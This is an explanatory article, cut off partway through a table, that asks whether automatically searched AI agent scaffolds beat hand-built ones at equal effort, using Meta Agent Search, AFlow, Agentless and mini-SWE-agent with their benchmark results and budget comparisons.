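# Do automatically designed AI agents beat hand-built ones given equal effort?

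## What is being compared when a search competes with a human designer?

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, for example by reading files, running commands and checking the results. The model produces text, and the code around it determines what the model receives, which actions it can take and what happens to its output. People usually write that code by hand, but since 2024 a growing number of researchers have had programs write, test and rewrite it, and many report that the results beat human designs. Whether such a claim is justified depends on which human design the researchers chose for comparison and how much time, computation and feedback went into each side.

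### The parts of an agent

The prompts, tools, memory and control code around a language model make up its scaffold, which many papers from 2026 call a harness. *SoL-Pi* (2026), a paper about a search for more efficient harnesses, describes the harness as presenting state to the model, exposing actions and processing feedback. The language model inside the scaffold is the base model. A comparison of scaffolds must use the same base model, with the same weights, because otherwise a better model could explain a better score.

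mini-swe-agent, a coding agent from the team that built the SWE-bench benchmark, is small enough to show where the line runs. A user points it at a software repository and describes a bug. The program sends the description to the base model, finds a shell command in the reply, runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and queries the model again, until the task is complete. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (2025), a programmer's reading of the source code, puts this core loop at 100 lines. Everything in it except the model is scaffold: the wording of the opening prompt, the choice of a command shell as the only tool, the rule for finding the command, the record of earlier outputs, the condition for stopping.

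The maintainers of SWE-bench use this one scaffold to compare language models on SWE-bench Verified, their set of 500 GitHub issues that human annotators checked for clarity and solvability. They say they do not tune it for higher scores. Version 2 made a small change, using tool calls instead of picking the command out of the model's text, but the maintainers warn that its results are not necessarily comparable with those from version 1.

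Research on scaffolds does the opposite, keeping the model fixed and changing the code. *ReCreate* (2026) reports a test of several human-designed scaffolds on one base model. The best scaffold solved 147 software issues, while 184 were solved by at least one scaffold, and the paper concludes that human designs "cap performance". The 37-issue gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because a language model's answers vary from run to run. Several runs of the best scaffold alone would probably also have solved more than 147 issues between them, so some of the 37 may be luck.

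### How a search produces a scaffold

Suppose a research group uses a program to improve mini-SWE-agent. The version the program starts from is the seed scaffold, and the version it returns is the discovered scaffold. How much the two can differ depends on what the search may change. A prompt search could reword the opening instructions. A search over code could also add a second tool, or a step that runs the repository's tests before the agent submits its fix.

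*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2025) reduces a common class of these searches to one loop. Its main reference is Meta Agent Search, the algorithm introduced in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024).

1. Start an archive, a list of scaffolds with their scores. El and colleagues put seven known hand-built designs in it.
2. Choose what to show the meta-agent, the language model that will write the next scaffold. El and colleagues compare three rules: show every design so far with its score, show only the original seven, or show the seven highest scorers to date. Some searches supply much more. Meta-Harness, a system from 2026, draws on past code, scores and execution traces (step-by-step records of what an agent did), according to *Video-RSI* (2026).
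3. Have the meta-agent propose a design. In Meta Agent Search it first describes an idea and then writes the code, and it reviews its own draft twice for novelty and mistakes.
4. Debug. If the code crashes, the meta-agent receives the error message and tries again, up to five times.
5. Score the new scaffold on the search set, the tasks whose scores guide the search. For most subjects Hu and colleagues used 128 questions. GPT-4 wrote the designs and the cheaper GPT-3.5 served as the base model inside them.
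6. Store the design and its score in the archive, and go back to step 2. Hu and colleagues did this 30 times for question answering and 25 times for a set of visual puzzles called ARC.
7. Select a winner, normally the design with the highest score on the search set.

Let A be the archive, φ the rule in step 2 and Π the meta-agent. In round t, the search draws a new scaffold f_t from Π(· | φ(A)), computes the scaffold's scores s_t on the search set and adds (f_t, s_t) to A. The winner is the f_t with the highest average score.

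That winning score is too high as an estimate of how good the scaffold is. Suppose thirty candidates would each answer half of all possible questions correctly. On 128 questions, a measured score has a standard error of about 4.4 points, and the highest of thirty independent scores is on average about two standard errors above the true value. The winner would therefore score about 59%, although its true accuracy is 50%. The inflation is smaller in practice because candidates that answer the same questions tend to score too high or too low together. Researchers can correct for it by measuring the winner only at the end, on held-out tasks that played no part in design or selection. *CHART* (2026) reports held-out scores for the search's winner and also the average of the top five candidates, each scored once, so that the result does not depend on a single lucky harness.

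A test set is no longer held out once someone uses it to choose among agents. Hu and colleagues kept separate test questions, but they picked the three ARC agents with the highest test accuracy to try on other base models. Those three agents' test scores on the original model therefore partly reflect selection.

### Why researchers expect the search to win

The expectation comes from *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay in which Sutton (2019) argues from seventy years of AI research that general methods which exploit computation beat methods which build in human knowledge. In chess, deep search defeated the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. General methods also won out in Go, twenty years later, and in speech recognition and computer vision. In the pattern he describes, researchers build their knowledge into a system, which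 helps in the short term, but progress then levels off and a breakthrough eventually comes from search and learning at larger scale.

Hu and colleagues argue that hand-designed agents should give way to automatically designed ones, just as hand-designed image features gave way to learned ones. They write that automated search now designs the best convolutional networks. They add that agents have so many building blocks, and these combine in so many ways, that people would take a long time to find the good combinations.

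This may well be right as a forecast, but it is poor evidence about a contest at equal effort. Sutton is writing about the long run, in which computation keeps getting cheaper, and he grants that human knowledge "always helps in the short term". Someone could accept the whole essay and still expect a good engineer with a week to beat a search with a $500 budget. The falling price of computation favours the search over time, and Hu and colleagues note that a newer and better model already cost less than a third as much as the one they had used. But cheaper models also help the engineer, who can use them to write and test code.

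The search also relies on human knowledge. Meta Agent Search normally starts with hand-built designs in its archive, and its prompt includes an instruction to take inspiration from the literature on agents. Hu and colleagues also report wins when starting from an empty archive, but even then the meta-agent was a model trained on human writing, presumably including that literature.

If learned solutions replace designed ones, better base models may eventually make elaborate scaffolds unnecessary, whether a search or a person designed them. Hu and colleagues saw a hint of this. The best ARC agent for GPT-3.5 had a complicated feedback mechanism, but on stronger models a design with simpler feedback did better.

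### Three comparisons

"Better than hand-built" can mean at least three things. The scores in this table are invented.

| The discovered scaffold (60%) against | Opponent's score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| its own seed | 40% | ahead by 20 points |
| the best existing human design | 62% | behind by 2 points |
| a human design made with the same effort | unknown | unknown |

A paper with these numbers could truthfully report a 20-point improvement over a hand-built agent, because people wrote the seed too. But the result would show only that the search improved on its starting point, which is easier when the seed is weaker. *SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from computer games. It compares several self-improvement methods on the same base model, each starting from its own seed scaffold. On new tasks in one game, the method HyperAgents raised its score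 fourfold, from 0.05 to 0.22. The seed for another method, AHE, scored 0.505 before any improvement, more than twice HyperAgents' final score. The game has only five evaluation tasks, so these figures are rough.

Some researchers make clear when their baseline does not measure human performance. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents rewrite the learning algorithm in a code repository, uses the repository's own algorithm as its baseline and runs it under the same conditions as the agent's version. The paper states that this baseline is not a human expert's attempt and so supports no claim about human performance.

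Hu and colleagues, by contrast, used the same hand-built baselines both as seeds in the starting archive and as the designs to beat. They call these baselines state-of-the-art, by which they mean designs that exemplify important advances and practices in the field. That definition fits a representative sample, but stronger designs may have existed for the same tasks. A claim about the best existing human design requires a comparison with the strongest one that the researchers can find and run on the same base model.

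Even a fair match against that opponent doesn't show which side would do better with equal effort. If the 62% design took a team of engineers a year and the search took a weekend, a two-point loss would be impressive for the search. If the engineers built their scaffold for a different model and never saw a task of this kind, a two-point win for the search would show little, since an afternoon of adjustment might have closed the gap. To fill in the last row of the table, somebody has to give human designers the same seed, search set and budget as the search, and measure what they build. Their designs might score 55% or 70%, and we can't narrow that down from the other two rows.

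### Four budgets

An equal budget has at least four parts, and a comparison can match some of them while leaving others wide open.

The first input to compare is human design hours, which both approaches require. Engineers spend them building a scaffold by hand, but people also have to write the seed, the meta-agent's prompt and the framework in which the meta-agent works for a search. The prompt in Meta Agent Search includes a list of common coding mistakes that Hu and colleagues collected, and they found that the list improved the generated code.

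Search compute is the cost of running the search loop. A run of Meta Agent Search cost about $300 for a question-answering subject and about $500 for ARC, mostly for testing candidates. El and colleagues write the total cost of a discovered scaffold as C₀ + n·C, where C₀ is the one-time cost of the search, C is the cost of running the scaffold on one task, and n is the number of tasks. It is easy to report only the second term. *HarnessFlow* (2026) compares its search with Meta-Harness on an equal budget of 15 candidates each. It also compares its discovered scaffold, at about $0.10 per task, with hand-engineered ones that cost two to three times as much and score lower, but those figures leave out the cost of the search. Matching C₀ to an engineer's time also requires an exchange rate between hours and computation, which is hard to set.

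Inference per task is the computation that the finished scaffold uses each time it runs. Increasing it often raises the score even when the design is no better. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, cites an analysis of 34 ways to use extra computation on each problem, such as majority vote (asking several times and taking the most common answer) and debate between copies of a model. The largest gain over a single chain of reasoning was 7.1 points, at roughly 20 times the computation. Discovered scaffolds can drift towards using more computation in this way. The best ARC agent from Meta Agent Search writes five candidate programs, collects four reviews of each, revises each three times and then makes a final decision. By a count from its published code, this takes up to 41 model calls for one puzzle, while the majority-vote baseline samples five answers.

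The usual score, pass@1, is the share of tasks solved when only one attempt per task counts. It does not correct for the number of model calls in that attempt, which may be one or 41. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) therefore compares evolved harnesses with both the initial harness's pass@1 and test-time scaling, in which the unchanged initial harness uses an equal budget for repeated attempts or revisions.

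The remaining budget is feedback, mainly scores and test results. Testing thirty candidates on 128 questions gives a search 3,840 graded answers, which it can use to drop bad ideas and build on good ones. Hu and colleagues' hand-built baselines ran with preset limits, such as two rounds for debate, and the paper doesn't describe a comparable cycle of scoring and revising them. For a fair comparison, a human designer would need the same graded answers, and the same execution traces if the search has them.

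Feedback also matters when the finished scaffold is running. Suppose, for simplicity, that the invented seed that solves 40% of tasks has a 40% chance on every task. If it may try twice, and a reliable test identifies a correct answer, it fails only when both attempts fail, which happens 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. Its score rises to 64% without any redesign, above both the discovered scaffold and the established human design. The gain on real tasks would be smaller, because an agent that fails a hard task once will usually fail it again. Still, a coding scaffold that can run the deciding tests before it submits an answer has an advantage over one that cannot, whoever designed them.

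## How strong can a simple hand-built scaffold be?

In 2024 most teams that competed on SWE-bench gave the language model a set of tools and let it decide what to do at each turn, sometimes for 30 or 40 turns on one issue. To test whether the model needed that freedom, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) built Agentless, a scaffold that never lets the model choose a tool or an action. It solved more issues than any open-source agent they compared it with.

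### Agentless

Agentless starts by looking for the code that needs editing. It gives the model the issue and the repository's directory tree, without any file contents, and asks which files probably need editing. A separate text search compares the issue with chunks of code and suggests more files. Agentless combines the two lists and keeps three files. It strips these down to the headers and comments of their classes and functions, and the model picks the ones worth reading. The model then sees full code for the first time and names the lines or functions to edit. Agentless runs this last step four times to get four sets of edit locations.

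The model writes ten patches for each set, giving 40 candidates per issue. Agentless first runs the repository's existing tests as regression tests, which check that a patch hasn't broken anything that worked before, and keeps the patches that break the fewest. The model also writes 40 candidate reproduction tests, which are meant to show the reported bug. Agentless discards any that don't show the bug on the original code and uses the most common of the rest. It then removes the patches that fail this test, unless they all fail, in which case it falls back on the regression results. Finally, it chooses a patch by majority vote among those that remain.

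With GPT-4o as the base model, this pipeline solved 96 of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite (32.00%) at an average cost of $0.70 per issue. These figures come from the later version of the paper; an early version reported 27.33% at $0.34. The table compares the later result with those of some open-source agents from the same period.

| Scaffold | Base model | Issues solved | Cost per issue |
|---|---|---|---|
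| Agentless | GPT-4o | 32.0% | $0.70 |
| AutoCodeRover-v2 | GPT-4o | 30.7% | not reported |
| Moatless | GPT-4o | 24.7% | $0.14 |
| SWE-agent | GPT-4o | 18.3% | $2.53 |
| OpenDevin with CodeAct | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.7% | $1.14 |
| SWE-agent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.0% | $1.62 |

Agentless's lead over AutoCodeRover-v2 is only four issues, which could easily be luck. It solved 41 more issues than SWE-agent did with the same model, a gap too large to be luck, and cost just over a quarter as much. Xia and colleagues copied the other scores from the official leaderboard or from each tool's own publication, so the agents did not all run under the same conditions. Several closed-source products also scored higher, including MentatBot, which solved 38% with GPT-4o, but most of these companies released only their final patches, so outsiders couldn't check how the products had arrived at them. SWE-bench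 Lite has flaws too (4.3% of its issue descriptions contain the exact fix), although Agentless kept its rank when Xia and colleagues removed the problematic issues.

Most of the difference between the two versions of Agentless seems to come from the reproduction tests. In the later version, a majority vote alone solves 77 issues. Adding the regression tests brings that to 81, about as many as the early version solved, and adding the reproduction tests brings it to 96. The reproduction tests are poor. The model produced a test that showed the bug for 213 issues, but only 94 of those tests passed with the developers' fix. Even so, a bad test helps when there are 40 patches to choose from. At least one of the 40 was correct for 126 issues, so a perfect selector would have solved 42% of the issues from the same patches.

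Agentless is therefore simple in its control code, but it makes heavy use of repeated attempts.

### Trying again on HumanEval

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *AI Agents That Matter*, tested how much repeated attempts can achieve with hardly any scaffold. They compared simple retry procedures with three published agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, using a version where every problem comes with example tests. "Retry" calls the model up to five times in all, until its code passes the example tests. "Warming" does the same but gradually raises the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. "Escalation" starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one each time a test fails.

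The published agents are more complex. Reflexion has the model write down why its code failed before trying again, LATS explores a tree of alternative solutions, and LDB uses a model to debug the code as it runs. The costs below are for all 164 problems, and each figure is an average of five runs.

| Procedure | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| One GPT-4 call per problem | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Retry (GPT-4) | 92.0% | $2.51 |
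| Warming (GPT-4) | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Escalation (four models) | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| Reflexion (GPT-4) | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LATS (GPT-4) | 88.0% | $134.50 |
| LDB (GPT-4) | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LDB (GPT-3.5) | 80.2% | $0.63 |

LDB with GPT-4 beats a single call by 3.7 points, but this is weak evidence for debugging because warming comes within 0.1 points of it for less than half the money. LATS costs about 55 times as much as warming and scores lower. Escalation is less accurate than GPT-4 alone because it stops when an answer passes the example tests, and a cheap model's wrong answer sometimes does. But it is more accurate and cheaper than LDB with GPT-3.5. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no paper that had compared its proposed agent with any of these three procedures on HumanEval.

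Kapoor and colleagues ran the published agents mostly with their original settings on newer models, which might have put those agents at a disadvantage. However, they found much the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions from June 2023. The choice of task is a more serious limitation, because HumanEval problems are short and come with tests that run quickly, which is ideal for retrying. Kapoor and colleagues say that planning and reflection may prove useful on harder programming tasks such as those in SWE-bench.

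### Where a fixed pipeline gets stuck

There is a good argument that Agentless wins only on the easier kind of repair. It decides where to edit before writing any code, and its tests can only discard patches, so it cannot go back if they show that the fault is in another file. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *Kimi-Dev* that such workflows struggle when a task needs several rounds of incremental changes. Xia and colleagues also found in their own results that closed-source agents with code search tools did better than Agentless when an issue gave no clue to the bug's location.

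Yang and colleagues measured the difference by training one model for both styles. They first trained Kimi-Dev, an open model with 72 billion parameters, to write patches and tests for a pipeline like Agentless. With one patch and one test per issue, it solved 48.0% of SWE-bench Verified, and with 40 of each it solved 60.4%. They then trained it further on 5,016 records of another model working inside SWE-agent, where a model can go back and revise its work repeatedly. After this training, it solved 48.6% with a single attempt in SWE-agent, about the same as the pipeline with one patch.

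The agent does better than the pipeline when an issue counts as solved if any of several attempts is correct. Ten attempts by the agent solved 74.0% of the issues, while the pipeline needed thirty to solve 73.8%. Yang and colleagues take this as proof of the agent's higher potential, but the evidence is weaker than that. Between the two measurements, the model was trained further on the 5,016 records, which came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a stronger model at this task. Some of the agent's advantage may come from that training.

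A second measurement isolates the effect of revision better. Yang and colleagues evaluated each fix after the agent had finished its first version but before it had tested it. Over three runs of the 500 issues, 605 of the 1,500 first fixes were correct. By the end of the runs 718 were correct, so the work after the first fix added about 7.5 percentage points. That work included writing and running tests as well as rethinking the patch, and the paper does not separate their effects.

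An agent's freedom to revise did not always lead to higher scores. Yang and colleagues list scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet of 50.8% in an Agentless-style pipeline with 40 patches and 49.0% in SWE-agent with one attempt. SWE-agent also includes plenty of human guidance. Its prompt recommends exploring the repository, reproducing the error, editing the code, rerunning the test and checking edge cases. These are largely the steps that Agentless fixes in its control code, but SWE-agent puts them in the prompt and lets the model repeat them.

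### A hundred lines and a shell

If a capable model can follow those steps by itself, the scaffold needs little more than a way to run commands. In 2025 the SWE-bench and SWE-agent team built mini-swe-agent to test whether an agent could be 100 times simpler and still work nearly as well. It has one tool and a loop of about 100 lines. It is shorter than Agentless and more flexible, because the model can return to any step.

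mini-SWE-agent solved 74% of SWE-bench Verified with Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, later reported that the scaffold solved 82.0% with both Claude Opus 4.7, at $2.42 per task, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, at $0.35 per task. In 2024, Agentless with GPT-4o solved 38.8% of the same benchmark.

Better models account for most of that rise. *SWE-TRACE* (2026), a paper on training coding models, lists scores of 9.0% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, 58.4% for OpenAI's o3 and 74.2% for Gemini 3 Pro, all using mini-SWE-agent. A hundred-line scaffold is enough only when the model can already search a repository and test its own work.

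Researchers widely use the small scaffold to evaluate models. *RealSWE* (2026), a benchmark built around realistic user requests, describes a shared mini-SWE-agent as common practice and uses it for all seven of its models. Harbor, a site that hosts agent benchmarks, says the same scaffold produced every leaderboard score for DeepSWE, a set of 113 long tasks in five programming languages. But the programmer Willison points out that the SWE-bench leaderboard uses one prompt for every model, so it doesn't measure the quality of different harnesses. A score of 82% shows that a simple scaffold can do well, but finding out whether a larger one would do better requires running both on the same model.

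### Larger scaffolds on the same model

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compares mini-SWE-agent with two other coding agents, Pi and OpenCode, by running three open-weight models in each on 642 tasks, 51 of which count as hard.

| Base model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% (43 hard tasks) | 96.6% (44) | 96.4% (44) |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% (45) | 96.0% (41) | 97.7% (45) |
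| Inkling | 89.9% (29) | 84.1% (21) | 91.6% (32) |

mini-SWE-agent is never more than 1.7 points behind the best of the three. For GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 this says little, because with scores above 95% no scaffold has much room to show an advantage. Inkling is more informative. On the hard tasks it solves 21 with Pi and 32 with OpenCode, so the choice of scaffold clearly can matter, and the smallest scaffold comes close to the better of the two. The comparison leaves out the Claude and GPT models, most of which ran only in their developers' own products, Claude Code and Codex. Those are the cases where one would most expect a professional scaffold to lead, since a company can develop the model and the product together.

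Older figures suggest that such a lead can be large. *SWE-TRACE* reports 58.4% for OpenAI's o3 in mini-SWE-agent, while Yang and colleagues report 69.1% in OpenAI's internal scaffold. For gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, they report 26.0% and 62.4%, respectively. I would not attribute all 36 points to the scaffold, because the higher score is for the model's high reasoning setting and *SWE-TRACE* does not give a setting for the lower one. The first version of mini-SWE-agent also required the model to write commands in plain text, which a model trained on a different format may do badly. If so, a small fix to the simple scaffold might close much of the gap.

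Specialisation helps on the same model too. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) compared scaffolds built for one benchmark with a generalist scaffold that uses the same general-purpose tools and prompts on every benchmark. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, SWE-agent beat the generalist in 11 of 12 comparisons. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, the specialised agent won 9 of 12. The generalist was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons. These results show that tailoring a scaffold to a task can help a good deal, but they don't show how mini-SWE-agent would have done, because the generalist isn't a shell-only agent.

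The best hand-built scaffold may also depend on the model. In the same study, Claude models did better at web browsing with the Browser-Use scaffold, while OpenAI models did better with SeeAct. A researcher who uses only one of them as the human baseline could unintentionally make an automated design search look better or worse.

### What a good baseline costs

The few paragraphs it takes to describe Agentless understate the work of building it, because they cover only the design choices that were kept. Xia and colleagues report experiments with alternatives at every stage. For instance, showing the model whole files instead of headers cost $0.15 per issue instead of $0.02 and found the right code less often. Merging the four sets of edit locations into one cut the number of solved issues from 96 to 85.

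Testing alternative settings is expensive. At $0.70 per issue, one full pass of Agentless over SWE-bench Lite costs $210. *EarlyEval* (2026), a paper on cheaper agent testing, describes teams routinely changing the prompt or scaffold and rerunning the benchmark dozens of times, for perhaps a few hundred dollars each time. Thirty full passes of Agentless would cost $6,300, excluding salaries. That is more than ten times the cost of one run of Hu and colleagues' automated search, though their tasks were much cheaper. The $6,300 is only an illustration, because Xia and colleagues do not say how many passes they made, and some experiments can reuse saved patches. They also tested the alternatives on the same 300 issues they used for the final score. If they chose their settings based on those results, their 32% is somewhat inflated, just as the winner of an automated search scores too high on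 the set used to select it.

The 100-line length of mini-SWE-agent likewise doesn't measure the work behind it. Its developers had already built SWE-bench and a much larger agent, and had presumably learned from that work what they could leave out.

The choice of baseline can decide the outcome of a comparison. Suppose that in 2024 a search had produced a GPT-4o scaffold that solved 30% of SWE-bench Lite. It would have beaten SWE-agent, a well-known human design on the same model, by almost 12 points, but trailed Agentless by 2. A search that starts from a strong baseline also has less room to improve. In one search for coding scaffolds, the shell-only seed already performed almost as well as Codex.

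mini-SWE-agent is now the obvious opponent for a discovered coding scaffold, since it is free, small and hard to beat by much. But a search that tunes its own scaffold on hundreds of graded runs and then beats the untuned mini-SWE-agent has beaten a design on which people chose not to spend that effort.

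## Do automatically designed workflows beat chain-of-thought and majority voting?

Early searches for agent designs mostly used questions with short answers, such as school maths problems, comprehension passages and multiple-choice science. For these questions, the scaffold has no files to open and often no code to run. It is usually a workflow, a fixed sequence of model calls in which the output of one call goes into the prompt of the next. The simplest hand-built workflows take a few lines of code. Published studies report that automatically designed workflows beat them by between less than one point and about 39 points.

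### The two baselines

Chain-of-thought is an instruction in the prompt for the model to write out its reasoning before it answers, so that later steps can build on earlier ones. It needs one model call.

A majority vote over several such answers helps more when the wrong answers differ from each other. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving a certain maths problem and never gives the same wrong answer twice. Two correct answers out of five are then enough to win the vote. If the program picks at random when all the answers differ, five samples raise the chance of success from 40% to about 71%, and ten raise it to about 96%. On a yes-or-no question, all the wrong answers are the same, so a vote over five samples would lower the chance of success from 40% to 32%. Most real questions fall between these two cases.

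Majority voting also helps only if the samples differ. At temperature 0 a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so voting over five samples adds almost nothing to a single answer. A researcher can therefore unintentionally weaken a voting baseline by taking too few samples or samples that are too alike.

### What Meta Agent Search reported

Hu and colleagues used seven hand-built workflows as both starting points and baselines for Meta Agent Search, including chain-of-thought and a majority vote over five answers. In Self-Refine, the model criticises and revises its answer up to five times. In a debate, copies of the model with different expert roles argue for two rounds. Step-back abstraction has the model state the relevant principles before it answers, role assignment has it choose an expert role, and Quality-Diversity collects deliberately different answers and combines them.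 The meta-agent then had 30 rounds to write a better workflow. It only had to write one function, because a framework of under 100 lines already handled the calls to the model.

Hu and colleagues ran a separate search for each of four benchmarks. DROP has questions about a passage that require counting or comparing, MGSM has grade-school maths problems in several languages, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. The final test used 800 held-out questions per benchmark, except GPQA, which used 166 questions, each run five times. The DROP figures are F1 scores, which give partial credit for an answer that overlaps with the reference answer. The other figures are percentages of correct answers.

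| Benchmark | Chain-of-thought | Vote of five | Best of the seven hand-built | Discovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 64.2 | 64.4 | 65.8 (role assignment) | 79.4 |
| MGSM | 28.0 | 28.2 | 39.0 (debate) | 53.4 |
| MMLU | 65.4 | 65.9 | 65.9 (vote) | 69.6 |
| GPQA | 29.2 | 30.5 | 31.6 (Self-Refine) | 34.6 |

The leads on DROP and MGSM are far too large to be due to luck in the final test. The leads on MMLU and GPQA, 3.7 and 3.0 points, could be due to luck, because the 95% intervals extend more than three points on either side of each score. The comparison favors the hand-built designs in one respect, because the table picks the best of seven by their scores on the test questions, while the search had to pick its winner on other questions.

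Hu and colleagues suggest that the model lacks the knowledge to answer many MMLU and GPQA questions, and no workflow can supply it. On reading and maths, the model makes mistakes that a second check can catch. This explanation fits the pattern in the table, though they did not test it directly.

An odd result in the same paper suggests that searches can differ a lot from one another. When the search started with an empty archive instead of the seven hand-built designs, it scored 14 points higher on MGSM (67.5%) but 5.5 points lower on DROP (73.9). Hu and colleagues think that having no examples encouraged more varied ideas in maths. They may be right, but chance could also explain part of the gap, because each starting condition has only one score on each benchmark.

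### AFlow's tree of workflows

*AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) attributes the weaknesses of Meta Agent Search to its archive, a single list that grows with every round until useful information gets lost in the prompt. AFlow replaces the list with a tree in which each point is a complete workflow. It searches the tree with an adapted form of Monte Carlo tree search, a family of algorithms that repeatedly pick a promising branch, extend it, score the result and record the score further up the tree.

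The search begins with a blank template that makes one model call. AFlow runs this template five times on a fifth of the benchmark's questions and keeps the questions whose scores vary most as its search set, presumably because a better workflow can change the outcome on those questions. Each round then has four steps.

1. Choose a workflow to modify, from among the best so far and the blank template.
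2. Show an optimizer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that workflow with a record of every earlier change to it, whether each change helped, and logs of its wrong answers. The optimizer rewrites a prompt or changes the code.
3. Run the new workflow five times on the search set and take the mean score.
4. Record under the parent workflow what changed and whether it helped.

The choice in step 1 is random but weighted by score. With n candidates, candidate i has probability

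P(i) = λ/n + (1 − λ) · exp(α(sᵢ − s_max)) / Σⱼ exp(α(sⱼ − s_max)),

where sᵢ is its score and s_max is the highest score. Zhang and colleagues set λ to 0.2, so a fifth of the probability is spread evenly and no candidate drops out entirely. They set α to 0.4. If scores are in percentage points, a workflow five points behind the leader gets e⁻², or about 14%, of the leader's weight in the second term.

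Zhang and colleagues give the optimizer ready-made parts, called operators, for common steps such as reviewing and revising an answer, combining several answers, and running tests on code. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the search added operators in rounds 2 and 3 and improved prompts in rounds 8 and 10. Some ideas failed. In round 5, the optimizer added a reviewer that changed answers without further reasoning, and accuracy fell.

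These are the scores on the other four-fifths of each benchmark after 20 rounds, with GPT-4o-mini as the base model. HotpotQA questions require facts from several passages, MBPP is a set of short programming tasks like HumanEval, and the MATH problems come from that benchmark's hardest level.

| Benchmark | Chain-of-thought | Vote of five | AFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 67.9 | 68.9 | 73.5 |
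| DROP | 78.5 | 78.8 | 80.6 |
| HumanEval | 88.6 | 91.6 | 94.7 |
| MBPP | 71.8 | 73.6 | 83.4 |
| GSM8K | 92.4 | 92.7 | 93.5 |
| MATH | 48.8 | 50.4 | 56.2 |
| Average | 74.7 | 76.0 | 80.3 |

Majority voting averaged 76.0, the highest of the six hand-built baselines, and AFlow beat it by 4.3 points. The paper's headline figure of 5.7% is the same gap as a percentage of 76.0. Some of AFlow's leads on individual benchmarks are small in absolute terms. The HumanEval test set has about 131 problems, so a three-point lead there is about four problems.

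MBPP accounts for more than a third of the total gain, and the choice of baselines matters most there. Zhang and colleagues mention that AFlow's workflows for MBPP resemble existing hand-built ones in which the model writes tests and runs them. None of the six baselines normally runs code; they answer directly, reason, vote, debate or reread their own work. The retry procedures that Kapoor and colleagues tried on HumanEval would have been a closer match, and a human designer who could use the same test-running operator would very likely have used it.

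The workflows also depended somewhat on their base model. On HumanEval with GPT-4o-mini, a workflow that AFlow had found for DeepSeek-V2.5 scored 90.8%, slightly below majority voting.

### Does the search learn from its own discoveries?

A search that only produces many designs and keeps the best relies on luck. Hu and colleagues believed that Meta Agent Search did more than this. They traced the feedback mechanism in their best agent for the ARC puzzles to ideas that had appeared separately in rounds 5, 11 and 12, and concluded that later designs built on earlier ones.

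El and colleagues tested this with their three rules for what the meta-agent sees: every design so far (as in the original algorithm), only the seven starting designs, or the seven best designs to date. When the meta-agent saw only the starting designs, every round was a fresh attempt. They ran each version three times on the four benchmarks that Hu and colleagues used. The table gives average scores on held-out questions.

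| Benchmark | Best starting design | Shown all discoveries | Shown none | Shown only the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| MGSM | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| GPQA | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

Search beat the starting library by 3.2 to 6.9 points on average, whatever information the meta-agent was given. GPQA scores hardly changed, and two of the three versions scored slightly below the best starting design on that benchmark.

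The full history did worse than no history, which supports Zhang and colleagues' complaint about the long list. The size of the effect is uncertain because nearly three-quarters of it comes from MGSM, where results varied a lot across only three runs. The difference on MGSM is 10.6 points, with a reported spread of 4.8 points with full history and 7.6 without. On the other three benchmarks, the difference is between 0.7 and 1.6 points.

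El and colleagues recommend showing the meta-agent only the best earlier designs. This scored slightly higher on the search set than showing it no earlier designs, averaging 60.3 against 60.0, but it scored lower on held-out questions. Their data show that a long history can hurt, but give little reason to think that a selected history beats fresh attempts.

These results are also a check on the original paper. The starting designs scored within about three points of their original scores on every benchmark. With the original rule, the gain over the best starting design was 7.1 points on DROP and 2.8 on MGSM, compared with the 13.6 and 14.4 that Hu and colleagues found. The lead on MMLU was similar in the two studies, but the lead on GPQA disappeared. A single search can evidently do much better than the average search, and a paper that reports one good result per benchmark doesn't show how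 often a user would get it.

El and colleagues found that the designs from a search overlapped heavily in the questions they answered correctly, particularly when the meta-agent saw only the best earlier designs. This overlap limits the gain from using several discovered workflows together, each on the questions that suit it.

### The same methods in another paper

*AgentFactory* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a separate comparison on the same base model. Its baselines are chain-of-thought, a majority vote of five, Meta Agent Search and AFlow, run on GPT-4o-mini and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, both from 2024. The paper's own system also fine-tunes the base model, so its scores don't belong in a comparison of scaffolds.

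AFlow beat majority voting on all eight benchmarks with both models. This is good evidence because AFlow was a rival to the team's own system, so they had no obvious reason to favour it. With GPT-4o-mini, the lead ranged from 0.7 points on GSM8K to 5.8 points on both MBPP and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

The absolute scores are harder to reconcile. Both papers selected 617 of the hardest MATH problems from the same four topics, though *AFlow* set aside a fifth of them for its search. With GPT-4o-mini as the base model, the papers report the following accuracies.

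| Method | In *AFlow* | In *AgentFactory* |
|---|---|---|
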